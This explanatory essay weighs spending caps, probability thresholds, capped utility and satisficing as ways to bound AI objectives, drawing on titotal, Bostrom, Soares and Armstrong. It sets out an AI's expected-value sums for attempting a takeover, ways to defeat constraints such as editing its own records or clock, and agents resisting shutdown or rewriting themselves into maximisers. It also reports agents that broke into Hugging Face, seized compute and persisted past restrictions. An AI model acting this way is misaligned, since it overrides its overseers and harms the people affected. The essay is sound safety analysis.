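# Replacing open-ended AI objectives with spending caps and probability thresholds, and what each replacement costs

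## Open-ended instructions and their bounded versions

People often give AI systems open-ended objectives, such as to do a job "as cheaply as possible" or to "maximise the probability" that it succeeds. Under such an objective, a more extreme result always counts as better. A system that has cut a bill to $8,000 still has a reason to look for a way to pay $7,900, and a system that estimates a 99% chance of success still has a reason to work on the last 1%. Many writers on AI safety worry that a very capable system could arrive at an extreme plan that the user never imagined and would have forbidden.

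One response is to reword the instruction so that the task has an end point. *Chaining the evil genie* (titotal, 2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the two standard rewrites. The first replaces "as cheaply as possible" with a spending cap, "for under $X". The second replaces "maximise the probability of success" with a probability threshold, "succeed with a probability of at least Y%". Both rewrites are bounded, meaning that once the stated limit or target is met, there is nothing further to gain. titotal holds that such changes reduce performance only slightly and improve safety a great deal, but critics dispute both claims.

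### Expected value and the maximiser

Most of the dispute concerns agents that choose by expected value. To find the expected value of a plan, take every outcome the plan might have, multiply the score of each outcome by its probability, and add up the results. In symbols,

E[U] = Σ P(s) · U(s),

where s runs over the possible outcomes, P(s) is the probability of each outcome under the plan, and U(s) is its score. A ticket that pays $100 with probability 0.3 and otherwise pays nothing has an expected value of $30. An agent that always picks the plan with the highest expected score is a maximiser.

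Decision theorists usually score outcomes by "utility", a number for how much an outcome is worth to whoever is choosing, rather than by an amount of money. *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (2013) treats maximising plain expected value as a special case of maximising expected utility. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) calls expected utility maximisation the standard assumption about instrumental rationality (choosing good means to whatever ends one has) in writing on machine learning and AI safety. So when people in those fields argue about what an advanced system would do with an instruction, they often have a maximiser in mind.

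"Maximise the probability of success" fits this scheme. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, a plan that succeeds with probability p has an expected score of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

"As cheaply as possible" fits less well. If the score is the money saved, the best plan is to do nothing, which costs $0, so anyone who gives this instruction must also have a success condition in mind, even if unstated. The economist Herbert Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* uses a textbook problem in which the condition is explicit. The task is to find the cheapest diet that provides minimum amounts of certain proteins, vitamins and minerals and keeps calories between a floor and a ceiling. Without those conditions, the cheapest diet is no food at all. Cost minimisation therefore already includes a bound on the quality of the result, and the spending cap adds one on the amount spent.

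### Four ways to buy 1,000 sensors

Suppose a company asks an agent to get 1,000 sensors delivered, and the agent finds four plans. The figures are invented, and the agent pays the chosen plan's cost whether or not the sensors arrive.

| Plan | Method | Cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary purchase | $9,000 | 96% |
| B | Ordinary purchase | $8,200 | 95% |
| C | Lie to the supplier to get a discount | $7,900 | 95% |
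| D | Buy up stock that others need | $30,000 | 99.95% |

A maximiser picks plan C if it is told to get the sensors as cheaply as possible with at least a 95% chance of success, and plan D if it is told to maximise the probability of success. Most companies would not want either plan carried out in their name.

The bounded rewrite requires a plan that costs under $10,000 and has at least a 95% chance of success. Plans A, B and C all qualify, so the shortfall, which is the difference between what the open-ended objective would have achieved and what the bounded rewrite achieves, depends on which one the agent chooses. The largest cost shortfall is $1,100, from choosing plan A at $9,000 instead of plan C at $7,900. The largest probability shortfall is 4.95 percentage points, from choosing plan B or C at 95% instead of plan D at 99.95%. No plan has both of these shortfalls. Plan A costs $1,100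 more than the minimum and is 3.95 points less likely to succeed than plan D, while plan B costs $300 more than the minimum and is 4.95 points less likely to succeed.

The spending cap excludes D, but the probability threshold alone would allow it, because 99.95% is above 95%. Neither bound excludes C, because its lie saves money, which keeps it under the cap, and it also meets the probability threshold.

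A maximiser that weighs cost against probability, rather than looking at one column at a time, can still behave badly without a bound, because its score leaves out the lie and the harm to other buyers. Suppose a delivery is worth V dollars to the company, and a plan's score is its chance of success times V, minus its cost. Plan C scores best for any V between about $8,300 and $110,000. From there up to roughly $532,000, plan A's extra percentage point is worth its extra $1,100, so A wins. Above that, the agent chooses D. Plan B never wins, since C offers the same chance for less. The company therefore gets an honest plan across a wide middle range of values, but only because the prices happen to fall that way.

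### Where a bound can go

A bound can apply to the resources a plan uses, the score given to each outcome, or the plan's expected score. These bounds can sound alike, but agents built on them choose differently.

An agent with a bound on resources discards any plan that exceeds it, such as one that costs more than $10,000 or takes longer than a week, and then chooses among the rest by whatever rule it had before. That rule may still be open-ended. One of titotal's examples is an AI in charge of a factory, told to build as many paperclips as it can in one minute. The instruction limits the time but not the number of paperclips, so the AI is still a maximiser within that minute.

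A bound inside the score changes the value of outcomes. A quantity cap, for example, limits how much output counts towards success. Let U be the number of paperclips and c a set level. The capped utility min(U, c) rises by one with each paperclip until it reaches c, then stays flat. The agent maximises the expected value, E[min(U, c)]. Here too the agent remains a maximiser, but paperclips beyond c add nothing to its score.

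A bound on the expected score leaves the scoring function U unchanged but lets the agent accept any plan for which E[U] ≥ c. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Stuart Armstrong, 2011) defines a satisficer this way. A probability threshold is a bound of this kind. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, the expected score equals the probability of success, so "at least 95%" means c = 0.95.

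Simon set out the idea behind satisficing in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). In his 1978 Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, he described satisficing as ending a search at the first option that meets one's "level of aspiration". His satisficer accepts a good enough option because it cannot find the best one, as he explained in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996), whereas writers on AI safety want an agent that stops at a good enough option even if it could do better.

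Capped utility and satisficing are easy to confuse because, when c is 9, both seem to mean that nine paperclips are enough. Three plans show how they differ.

| Plan | E[U] | E[min(U, 9)] |
|---|---|---|
| 9 paperclips for certain | 9 | 9 |
| 90% chance of 10 paperclips, otherwise none | 9 | 8.1 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, otherwise none | 10 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

The gamble in the bottom row comes from a reader's comment on Armstrong's post. It will almost certainly produce nothing, but the prize of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips is so large that the expected score is 10, so a satisficer with a target of 9 may accept it. An ordinary maximiser would prefer it to the other two options. Under the capped utility, paperclips beyond the first nine add nothing to the score, so the gamble's expected score is close to zero. This is much closer to the intention of a user who needs nine paperclips.

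The middle row is Armstrong's own example, and there the satisficer has the advantage. A satisficer that is 90% sure it has made ten paperclips has reached its target and can stop. An agent with the capped utility has an expected utility of only 8.1 and can still gain by raising that probability. Even after making nine paperclips, it may be unsure of the number, and Armstrong pictures it obsessively counting them.

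A cap can replace one open-ended objective, making as many paperclips as possible, with another, making success as likely as possible. Suppose the score is 1 for nine or more paperclips and 0 for fewer. An agent that maximises the expected score maximises the probability of at least nine paperclips. The user would also need to set a probability threshold at which the agent can stop.

Other readers of Armstrong's post noticed that satisficing does not determine a choice when several plans pass. Given the bounded sensor instruction, a satisficer might take whichever of A, B and C it finds first. If its designers have it break ties by price, it always takes C, just as it would under the original cheapest-plan instruction. If they drop the spending cap and have it break ties by probability, it takes D. The tie-breaking rule is therefore part of the specification, but a wording such as "under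 $10,000 and at least 95%" leaves it out.

Designers can also bound the expected score from above. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) studies agents that aim for an expected score equal to a target value or within a target range, called an aspiration. The agent chooses among the plans that meet the aspiration by separate performance and safety criteria, which serve as an explicit tie-breaker. With a range of 9 to 9.5 paperclips, such an agent would reject the bottom row of the table because 10 is too high. It would still judge plans by their average score, though, and a gamble with one-tenth of that row's chance and nine times its prize would fall within the range, with an expected score of 9.

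### What counts as capability given up

Critics of bounded rewrites say that they sacrifice capability, and the word covers several losses that need separate measurement.

The most obvious drawback is a worse result on the same task. The company may pay $9,000 for sensors it could have bought for $7,900, or accept a 5% risk of failure when a plan with a 0.05% risk was available. Anyone who knows the available plans can calculate this shortfall. It can be zero, since a satisficer that happens to choose plan C spends no more than a cost-minimiser would. But that saving comes from the lie, so the company may not welcome it.

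A bound can also prevent an agent from attempting some tasks. If the company had set its spending cap at $7,500, none of the four plans would qualify, and the agent would have to report failure or ask for more money. In a comment on titotal's post, a reader named Mauricio argued that an AI that considers only the next minute will probably be bad at long-term planning, and that an AI that pursues only very small goals cannot solve a problem its users do not know how to break into small pieces. Comparing results on finished tasks would miss this loss, because the agent never starts these tasks.

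A bounded instruction can also weaken an agent's position against competitors. Mauricio also pointed out that a safety measure has to keep a system's performance competitive, since developers may otherwise build less restricted systems. The size of this loss depends on what competitors do, and it can be large even if the agent falls only slightly short on each task. A trading firm that is a fraction of a second slower than its rivals may lose nearly every trade, while a firm that overpays for sensors by $1,100 once a year will hardly notice.

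In the sensor market, the bounded agent could lose completely to a competitor. Suppose a rival's agent has an open-ended instruction to maximise its probability of success, and the rival can afford plan D. Its agent then buys up the stock that plans A, B and C rely on, leaving the bounded agent with none of the three acceptable plans it had a day earlier.

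## The view that bounded versions are safer and cost almost nothing

titotal posted *Chaining the evil genie* on 30 August 2022, in reply to an argument that appears in many introductions to AI risk. Somebody proposes a goal for a very capable AI, such as finding a cure for cancer. A critic points out that the AI could satisfy the letter of the goal and still cause a disaster, for instance by giving everyone tumours so that it has more cases to study. The first person adds a condition, the critic finds a way around it, and after a few rounds they agree that no wording is safe. titotal thinks they give up too early. The critic's third loophole may be far harder to exploit than the first, and if so, the conditions are working.

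Bounds are the first kind of condition titotal recommends. They don't have to limit total output, because anyone who wants more can run the system again after it shuts down. titotal counts the extra shutdowns as an advantage, because turning a dangerous system on is easy, while turning it off might go wrong. Restarting works better for making paperclips than for a ten-year research project, but plenty of ordinary work is more like making paperclips.

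### How a cap changes the agent's sums

Suppose an agent scores one point for every paperclip. It can either run a factory and make a trillion paperclips (10¹²) or try to take over the world and turn everything within reach into paperclips. In a comment under the post, titotal estimated that a cap of a trillion would cut the expected value of a takeover by about 50 orders of magnitude, which implies that a successful takeover would yield around 10⁶² paperclips without the cap. If the takeover succeeds with probability p and yields nothing if it fails, its uncapped expected score is p × 10⁶². That beats the factory whenever p is greater than 10⁻⁵⁰, and no security measure could push the odds that low.

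If the score is capped at a trillion, a successful takeover earns 10¹² points, the same as the factory, so its expected score falls to p × 10¹², where p is its probability of success. The agent prefers a takeover only if it is more likely to succeed than the factory, so if the factory has a 99.9% chance of making its trillion, p must exceed 99.9%. The user loses almost nothing, since a trillion paperclips would flood the market anyway. A maximiser could still pursue the remaining 0.1% by guarding the factory or endlessly recounting its output.

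The figure of 50 orders of magnitude is too high, although correcting it doesn't change the conclusion. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁵³ kilograms of ordinary matter, enough for about 10⁵⁶ one-gram paperclips, so 44 would be closer.

titotal added that a time limit would have the same effect as a cap, even a limit of 100 years. That is too optimistic. An agent that never left Earth would still have enough matter for more than 10²⁷ paperclips, so a takeover with one chance in 10¹⁵ of succeeding would have a better expected score than the factory. A time limit protects people only when it is too short for a takeover. In titotal's one-minute factory example, the AI might know how to design tiny machines that produce a billion paperclips a second, but it could not build them in time. Short limits also restrict deception. An AI with no deadline could behave well for 20 years while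 it gained strength, whereas an AI with a month has to act within the month.

### The combined goal

titotal puts these strategies together in one instruction. The AI is to build no more than a million paperclips, for under $10,000, within the next year. It must not cause any human death, directly or indirectly, or shorten the lifespan of any group of people by more than ten years.

| Clause | Failure it should block |
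|---|---|
| At most a million paperclips | Seizing resources to make ever more paperclips |
| Under $10,000 | Buying large amounts of equipment or computing power |
| Within a year | Hiding for decades to grow stronger |
| No deaths | Releasing machines that keep spreading after the AI stops |
| No group loses more than ten years of life | Harming people in ways that kill them only later |

titotal explains the year and the ban on deaths but not the spending cap or the lifespan limit, so the purposes in those two rows are guesses.

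Each clause covers a gap in another. An AI with only a quantity cap might expect someone to switch it off before it finishes, and so hide until it is powerful enough to prevent that. A one-year deadline leaves too little time for this. An AI with only a deadline might release self-replicating machines that carry on without it, but the ban on deaths rules this out because those machines would eventually kill someone. An AI with only the ban on deaths might invent a way of freezing everyone on Earth in time. With a deadline as well, it would have no reason to keep them frozen after the year ended.

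Critics may reply that an AI could enslave humanity without killing anyone, for example by keeping people's brains in jars. titotal answers that nobody could do this to seven billion people without at least one accidental death, such as from a failed operation or a fall into a ditch while running away.

Some of the clauses are weaker than they look. The $10,000 limit covers only what the AI spends, so it doesn't rule out stealing. One of titotal's tests for the ban on deaths counts an action only if it has more than about a 90% chance of killing someone, so the AI could take several actions that each have an 80% chance. titotal also proposes other tests, including a review every ten minutes of everything the AI has done. A ban with no threshold would be too strict, because a year of deliveries by lorry carries some risk of a fatal accident. The AI might then make no paperclips at all, which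 would still satisfy the goal of making "at most one million".

### The unbeatability hypothesis

People who conclude that constraints are pointless rely on a usually unstated premise, which titotal calls the unbeatability hypothesis. It holds that the chance of a successful AI takeover never falls below some high level, however many constraints designers add. If this is false, adding constraints is more like debugging, and designers should keep doing it. The chance might fall from 99% with the first wording to 90% after one fix and 80% after the next.

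titotal's case against the hypothesis has four steps. They concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a system that can match people at most kinds of mental work.

1. An AI needs some level of capability, X, to take over the world without constraints, and a higher level, Y, to do it within a given set of constraints.
2. Designers can choose constraints that put Y far above X, and above anything people would call AGI.
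3. Smarter systems are harder to build, so early AGI systems will probably fall below Y.
4. Designers can therefore make a takeover by an early AGI very unlikely by adding constraints.

To support the second step, titotal compares running a marathon, which many people could train for, with running one in under two hours on broken legs, which nobody could do. The constraints can still leave the AI useful, because taking over the world involves steps, such as disabling armies, that making paperclips does not. Designers only have to make exploiting each loophole harder than doing the job honestly, rather than close every loophole.

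The commenter Lumpyproletariat objected to the second step. Suppose attackers have a 50% chance of breaching a wall of red bricks. Adding a second wall of blue bricks does not cut the chance to 25%, because whatever gets through red bricks will probably get through blue ones. If attackers who breach the first wall have a 95% chance of breaching the second, the extra wall lowers their overall chance of getting through only from 50% to 47.5%.

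Constraints on an AI can fail together because the same people write all of them, with the same blind spots. Under the combined goal, the AI has to track how many paperclips it has made, how much it has spent, what the date is and whether anyone has died. If it reads all of this from records it can edit, it can defeat every clause by changing the records.

titotal replied that some constraints are strong enough on their own. No army could conquer medieval France in one second, preparation included, and AI developers have an advantage that the French lacked, since they build the invader themselves. This rescues the second step for a few very strict constraints, though a one-second deadline would also prevent nearly all useful work. It does not show that a pile of weaker ones adds up to safety. Another commenter, Chris Leong, thought a small number of well-chosen constraints would work better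 than a long list, and titotal largely agreed.

### How capable early systems are

The third step depends on how quickly AI improves. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would need. In January, METR (2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or about 17-fold a year. If a set of constraints made a takeover 1,000 times harder on the same scale, ten doublings at that rate would close the gap in about two and a half years. Task length is a crude measure of the ability to take over the world, but on any measure that keeps rising, fixed constraints only delay the point at which an AI could do so.

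So far the third step has held. METR's researchers concluded that the agents of February and March 2026 could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from a company that was looking for it, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. They also warned that this could change rapidly, according to Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026). In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that they also took control of a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. This was a serious incident, but far less than taking over a country.

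The remaining margin is hard to judge. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. A developer who relies on titotal's argument needs to know that a system is below Y, but tests are becoming a less reliable way to find out.

### Whether most goals lead to power-seeking

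The genie argument assumes that most goals give an AI a reason to gather power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Gallow points out in *Instrumental divergence* (2024) that something can be useful without being worth the trouble of getting it. A billion dollars would help most people with their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure.

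Gallow gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. This AI has no reason to invent technology, hoard resources or improve its own mind, because all of these would delay the delivery.

This goal is open-ended, since a faster delivery always counts as better. The AI doesn't seek power because the errand takes minutes and gathering power takes much longer, though it might still run someone over on the way to the store. On a longer job, the same wording can have the opposite effect. Russell imagines an AI told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which spends weeks giving everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test its drugs. The effect depends on how long the job takes compared with a grab for power. titotal makes the same comparison when setting time limits.

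Gallow formally models an agent with unknown goals as having random desires, which makes it equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. A commenter on *Instrumental Convergence?*, the draft Gallow posted on the forum LessWrong, objected that this result compares whole plans, while the worry is about how plans begin. If ten plans are equally likely to be the best and nine of them start by gaining resources, the agent is still equally likely to prefer either plan in any pair, but it has a 90% chance of starting by gaining resources. Gallow accepted that the agent would have this kind of bias. It would also be biased against plans with unpredictable results, and Gallow did not know which bias would be stronger.

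The published paper also finds that such an agent is biased towards keeping its present desires. Rhyss (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argues that rationality does not require this. Gallow concludes that these biases together give at most weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney's later reply, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more useful for bounded goals. Tarsney argues that near-absolute power would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless seeking it has serious downsides or they already expect a very good result without it. An agent with a capped score and a reliable factory expects a very good result, so his analysis supports the cap. But he also notes that agents who are easy to please still want the power to prevent a few bad outcomes, which for this agent would include losing the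 factory.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that even an open-ended instruction would lead to disaster, because agents usually care about several things at once. He would not rob a bank, for example, even if he could get away with it. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It replied that it would not infect everyone with tumours. The answer shows that the model could identify the problem with that plan, but not how it would behave during a long task. If Thorstad is right, bounds add less safety than titotal thinks, because the open-ended version is less dangerous to begin with.

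### Whether the AI has the goal its users wrote down

titotal's argument is mostly about "outer alignment", the choice of a safe goal. Getting the AI to actually have that goal is a separate problem, "inner alignment", which titotal leaves largely open. If developers use the computer's clock to enforce a deadline, for example, the AI might change the clock. The gap affects the four-step argument directly. Y is the capability an AI needs to take over while keeping to its constraints, and an AI that has picked up some other goal in training needs only X. In *What goals will AIs have?*, a survey of possible answers for a hypothetical future system, the written specification is just one hypothesis among several.

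In February 2026 Jemal Young asked on LessWrong how a model could come to have open-ended goals. Young suggested that developers might train it on tasks with no end point, or reward it for collecting points without limit. Training might also produce, by chance, a model that pursues an unlimited goal internally, but Young thought this very unlikely because the goal would have to do better in training than simpler habits. Young also did not expect doubt about whether a task was finished to turn a model into a maximiser, and argued that current models stop when a result is good enough.

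The simplest answer was that people will ask for open-ended behaviour. Someone will tell a capable model to go out and make the world better, and doing this well will require open-ended aims of some kind. Another answer was that today's models stop mainly because they cannot keep track of very long tasks, so a more capable model with the same values could start maximising. A third was that capable minds care about things far outside their training. For example, a person who learned that the world was a simulation would want to protect the computer running it, although nothing in their life had prepared them for that. titotal's advice helps only with the first of these problems, since users can choose not to give such instructions.

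*Early stage goal-directednesss* contains a similar disagreement. One side holds that nobody can do years of open-ended research without constantly setting new goals. A sceptic replies that being good at pursuing many goals does not give a system one overriding goal of its own.

Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, gave a more specific reason for doubt in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in June 2026. Developers reward models for their performance on tasks lasting perhaps a week or a month at most. If a model learns to cheat, Shah therefore expects it to seek a high score over that period. A plan to take over the world would need a much longer-term goal. He accepts that short-term habits might carry over to longer tasks, but does not expect it by default.

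The following month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described an internal model built to work for very long periods. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI also wrote that such models may act on their own for days or weeks. Young wondered whether training tasks were getting longer too, which would weaken Shah's argument. A model can persist at a task that has a clear end, so persistence alone does not prove an open-ended goal. But a model that keeps looking for a way past a restriction does not fit Young's description of models that settle for good enough.

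## The view that a bounded wording leaves the optimiser in place

titotal's case for bounds assumes that an agent stops once it has nothing further to gain. Critics reply that rewording an instruction rarely puts an agent in that position. An agent that maximises the expected value of a capped score can almost always gain a little more, because it can almost always become a little surer of reaching the cap. An agent with a probability threshold can stop, but it can also pick an extreme plan, since extreme plans pass the threshold too. Either way, the user has changed the target and left the search for plans as powerful as before.

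### The last fraction of a per cent

Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argues that an AI told to make one million paperclips and stop, so that it doesn't turn everything into paperclips, would still have reason to continue after making them. A reasonable AI never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed, since it may have miscounted or its memories may be false. Counting the paperclips again therefore has a higher expected score than halting, and building better counting equipment may score higher still. Bostrom uses the term "infrastructure profusion" for an AI turning more and more of the world into equipment for serving a modest goal.

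Recounting the paperclips helps only because the AI can correct any mistake it finds. Suppose the AI is 99.9% sure that it has made a million, and each recount catches half of the remaining mistakes in time to fix them. One recount raises its chance of success to 99.95%, a second to 99.975% and a third to 99.9875%. The gains halve each time but never reach zero, and the AI has no other use for its time. Asking for anything between 900,000 and 1,100,000 paperclips reduces the AI's doubt without removing it.

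Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to align very capable AI, made the same point in a talk that MIRI published as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* (2017). The talk uses the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. Soares gives the broom a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Extra water adds nothing to the score once the cauldron is full, but a broom that is 99.9% sure it is full and has resources to spare will keep pouring to raise that probability, in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim. The broom also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since being switched off would lower its chance of success.

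Soares blames the flood on two faults. The broom maximises its expected score, and that score leaves out nearly everything else Mickey cares about. Both faults are necessary, because the broom would do great damage for the last fraction of a per cent of certainty only if its score ignored that damage. Soares suggests that Mickey's own score would include −10 for a flooded workshop and −1,000,000 for a death. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% certainty that the cauldron is full gains the broom 0.0009 points. With Mickey's full score, it would pour another bucket for that gain only if the chance of a flood were below 9 in 100,000.

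MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a simpler task in *Mild optimization*, an article in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment. An AI scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Painting more than one car earns nothing extra, but a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car still ranks above one with a 0.999 chance. Yudkowsky adds that if every plan has a better alternative that uses slightly more energy, an agent that always prefers the better plan will use all the energy it can reach.

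That condition is hard to meet. An agent that rounded its probabilities to six decimal places would treat 0.9999995 as 1 and calculate no benefit from further work. The rounding would act as an unintended probability threshold.

The argument also requires the AI to be a maximiser. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, an earlier talk that uses the same cauldron example, defends this assumption by arguing that agents advanced enough to have lost most of their plainly bad habits will behave as if they had coherent probabilities and a consistent utility function. Even if this is right, a consistent utility function can penalise floods or wasted effort, so it need not be the broom's bare score of 0 or 1.

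### When a takeover is a bad bet

titotal's capped paperclip factory had no reason to attempt a takeover, because a failed attempt would have cost it an almost certain success. This protection weakens once the job is done. If a million paperclips are already sitting in a warehouse, people who defeat the AI have little reason to destroy them. Let p be the AI's confidence that the job is done, s the chance that a takeover succeeds, and r the chance that a failed takeover undoes the job. Suppose also that a successful takeover would let the AI remove all remaining doubt. Compared with halting, the takeover raises the expected score if

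s(1 − p) > (1 − s) · r · p.

The left side is the expected gain from removing the doubt, and the right side is the expected loss from a failed attempt. If p is 0.999, the results are as follows.

| Chance that a failed takeover undoes the job (r) | The takeover pays if its chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 0% | 0% |

An AI with almost no chance of taking over the world would still try if failure could not reduce its number of paperclips and no other action served its goal better.

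A more capable AI has a better chance of taking over, but it is also likely to be surer of its count. If p rises from 0.999 to 0.999999 while r stays at 0.1%, the required chance of success goes back up from 50% to 99.9%. Easy checks also raise the required chance, since an AI that has already recounted its paperclips has less doubt left to remove. A capped maximiser therefore need not become steadily more dangerous as it improves. Its behaviour depends on whether its doubt shrinks faster than the harm it expects from failure.

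### Deadlines and repeated tasks

One way to stop the checking is to fix a time frame as well as a quantity. Suppose the AI scores 1 if a million paperclips exist at midnight tonight. If it discovers tomorrow that it was one short, it can't fix the shortfall, so a recount tomorrow can't raise its score.

Gallow's AI, told to deliver milk "as soon as possible", might gather resources after the delivery to make sure that the milk arrived, because a late delivery is still better than none. If it were told to deliver the milk "within the next ten minutes", it would have no such reason to gather resources once the ten minutes were up.

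A deadline does not limit what an AI does beforehand. An AI with a year to make a million paperclips could finish in a week and spend the other 51 weeks guarding and counting them. Bostrom's point about doubt also applies here, since an AI that never assigns zero probability to anything will still see some chance that the deadline has not passed. But its reason to keep working is much weaker than it would be without a deadline, because more work helps only if the AI is wrong about both the time and the count.

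Repeating the task can also discourage endless checking. Suppose the AI must make exactly ten million paperclips every year. Seizing the planet to recount this year's output could provoke human resistance or cause some unforeseen disaster, and either could stop next year's production. After thousands of recounts, both are far more likely than an undetected counting mistake, so the AI does better to stop recounting and continue production. However, an AI with a task every year always has future production to protect, which gives it a reason to resist being switched off.

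### Putting a price on effort

Designers can also make the agent count the cost of its effort. Suppose success is worth $20,000, and the agent maximises $20,000 × p minus its costs, where p is the probability of success. Raising p from 0.999 to 0.9999 is then worth $18, and raising it to 0.99999 is worth another $1.80. Even raising p from 0.999 to 1 is worth only $20, so at 0.999 the agent will turn down a recount that costs $25. Bostrom similarly says an AI might stop if its goal also penalises plans with excessively wide effects.

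Such an agent stops checking, but every dollar it saves improves its score, so in the sensor market it would still lie to the supplier. If the score treats income as a negative cost, the agent can improve it without limit by making money. Designers can prevent this by setting the minimum cost at zero, but the agent will still look for ways to reach zero. If designers penalise computing time instead, the agent gains by finding ways to compute that the meter doesn't record.

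Yudkowsky raises the same problem for an AI that tries to minimise its impact on the world beyond its task. While painting one car pink, it would search as hard as it could for ways to push the measured impact towards zero. If the measure has a subtle flaw, this search is likely to find it. He would rather have an AI that gets its impact fairly low and then stops trying to lower it.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, thought that ordinary language could solve the problem by telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people, disturbing the world or preventing it from going on as usual. The commenter argued that an AI that cannot understand those conditions cannot be trusted to understand "make ten paperclips" either. But the conditions are harder to understand than the task, because judging whether the world is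 going on as usual means deciding which of countless changes matter, while recognising a paperclip takes only one concept. A maximiser would also try to make the probability of meeting all these conditions as high as possible, so the instruction would still need to specify what probability is enough.

### Plans that pass a threshold

A probability threshold gives the AI a point at which it can stop. If it may carry out any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of producing a pink car, it can buy a tin of paint, use it and stop. Yudkowsky accepts that this rule permits moderate behaviour, but objects that it also permits extreme behaviour, because a plan with a 0.99999999 chance meets the threshold too.

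A satisficer can choose the extreme plan, but it isn't driven towards it as a capped maximiser is. How often it chooses that plan depends on which plans it considers and how it picks among those that meet its threshold. Yudkowsky thinks extreme optimisation could enter an AI's reasoning in many places, because the AI often needs some good option and taking the top-ranked one is as easy as taking any other. Soares has a related worry about systems with modest goals whose parts maximise something else, such as the efficient use of memory.

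Optimisation can also take place outside the AI. A thermostat, for example, pushes a room towards a set temperature. An AI might build many such devices as part of an ordinary plan, and it is hard to say when they amount to a second agent.

### Armstrong's satisficer

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong takes this further. He argues in three steps that a satisficer able to rewrite itself can easily reach its target by becoming a maximiser.

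1. For any score U, the expected score is at least as high with a maximiser in charge as with a satisficer, because a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected score and a satisficer sometimes does not.
2. If a satisficer has a strategy that reaches its target, it can therefore also reach the target by turning itself into a maximiser and letting the maximiser carry out that strategy or a better one.
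3. If the strategy is complicated and the rewrite is simple, the rewrite is the easier way to succeed.

Armstrong concludes that, without very well-designed rules against such rewrites, people should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

Armstrong notes that the first step may not hold if other agents punish an agent for being a maximiser. One reader thought this would often happen, since a bid for world domination invites opposition while modest requests usually succeed. The third step also needs the assumption that a satisficer prefers the easier of two plans that both reach its target, and Armstrong's satisficer has no such preference. The first two steps therefore show only that it may become a maximiser, a weaker claim than the "want" in the title.

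A reader called BruceyB gave an example in which the satisficer has to change. Sally has a target of nine paperclips and appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she turns those down.

Before the toss, Sally knows that if she wins as a satisficer, she will accept the nine, because nine meets her target. Her expected score is therefore ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would turn down the nine and take the ten, for an expected score of ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Sally can reach her target only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

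Sally has to rewrite herself only if the target is above 8.5 and no higher than nine. With a lower target, she could stay as she is. With a higher one, she would turn down the first offer even as a satisficer, so rewriting herself would gain nothing. Choosing at random between the acceptable prizes would not help her either, because her expected score would be 8.75.

Another reader replied that the result depends on what is capped. BruceyB caps Sally's expected score and lets the value of paperclips keep rising. If the score itself is capped instead, so that a tenth paperclip is worth nothing to her, the advantage of becoming a maximiser disappears.

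| What Sally scores | Expected score if she accepts nine | Expected score if she holds out for ten |
|---|---|---|
| Every paperclip | 8.5 | 9 |
| Paperclips up to nine | 8.5 | 8.5 |

But when the limit is part of the score, Sally is already a maximiser, and she has the same reason as the broom to keep raising her chance of success.

Sally could also avoid the rewrite by choosing a whole strategy before the toss and sticking to it. The strategy "If I win, refuse the nine" has an expected score of nine, so it passes. In this game she would then act as a maximiser would. In other games, where several strategies pass, she could still use her own tie-breaking rule. One reader pointed out that this keeps her closer to a satisficer than to a pure maximiser.

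A satisficer that cannot edit its own code could build a maximiser to do the job. One commenter thought this was the more realistic danger, because the maximiser might keep gathering resources after the satisficer had what it needed. Another added that the satisficer need not build a maximiser, since a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself would be dangerous enough.

Armstrong tried to design an AI that would remain a satisficer, by requiring that its expected score never fall below the target after reaching it. He found that such an AI would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the target, so that no new information could lower its expected score.

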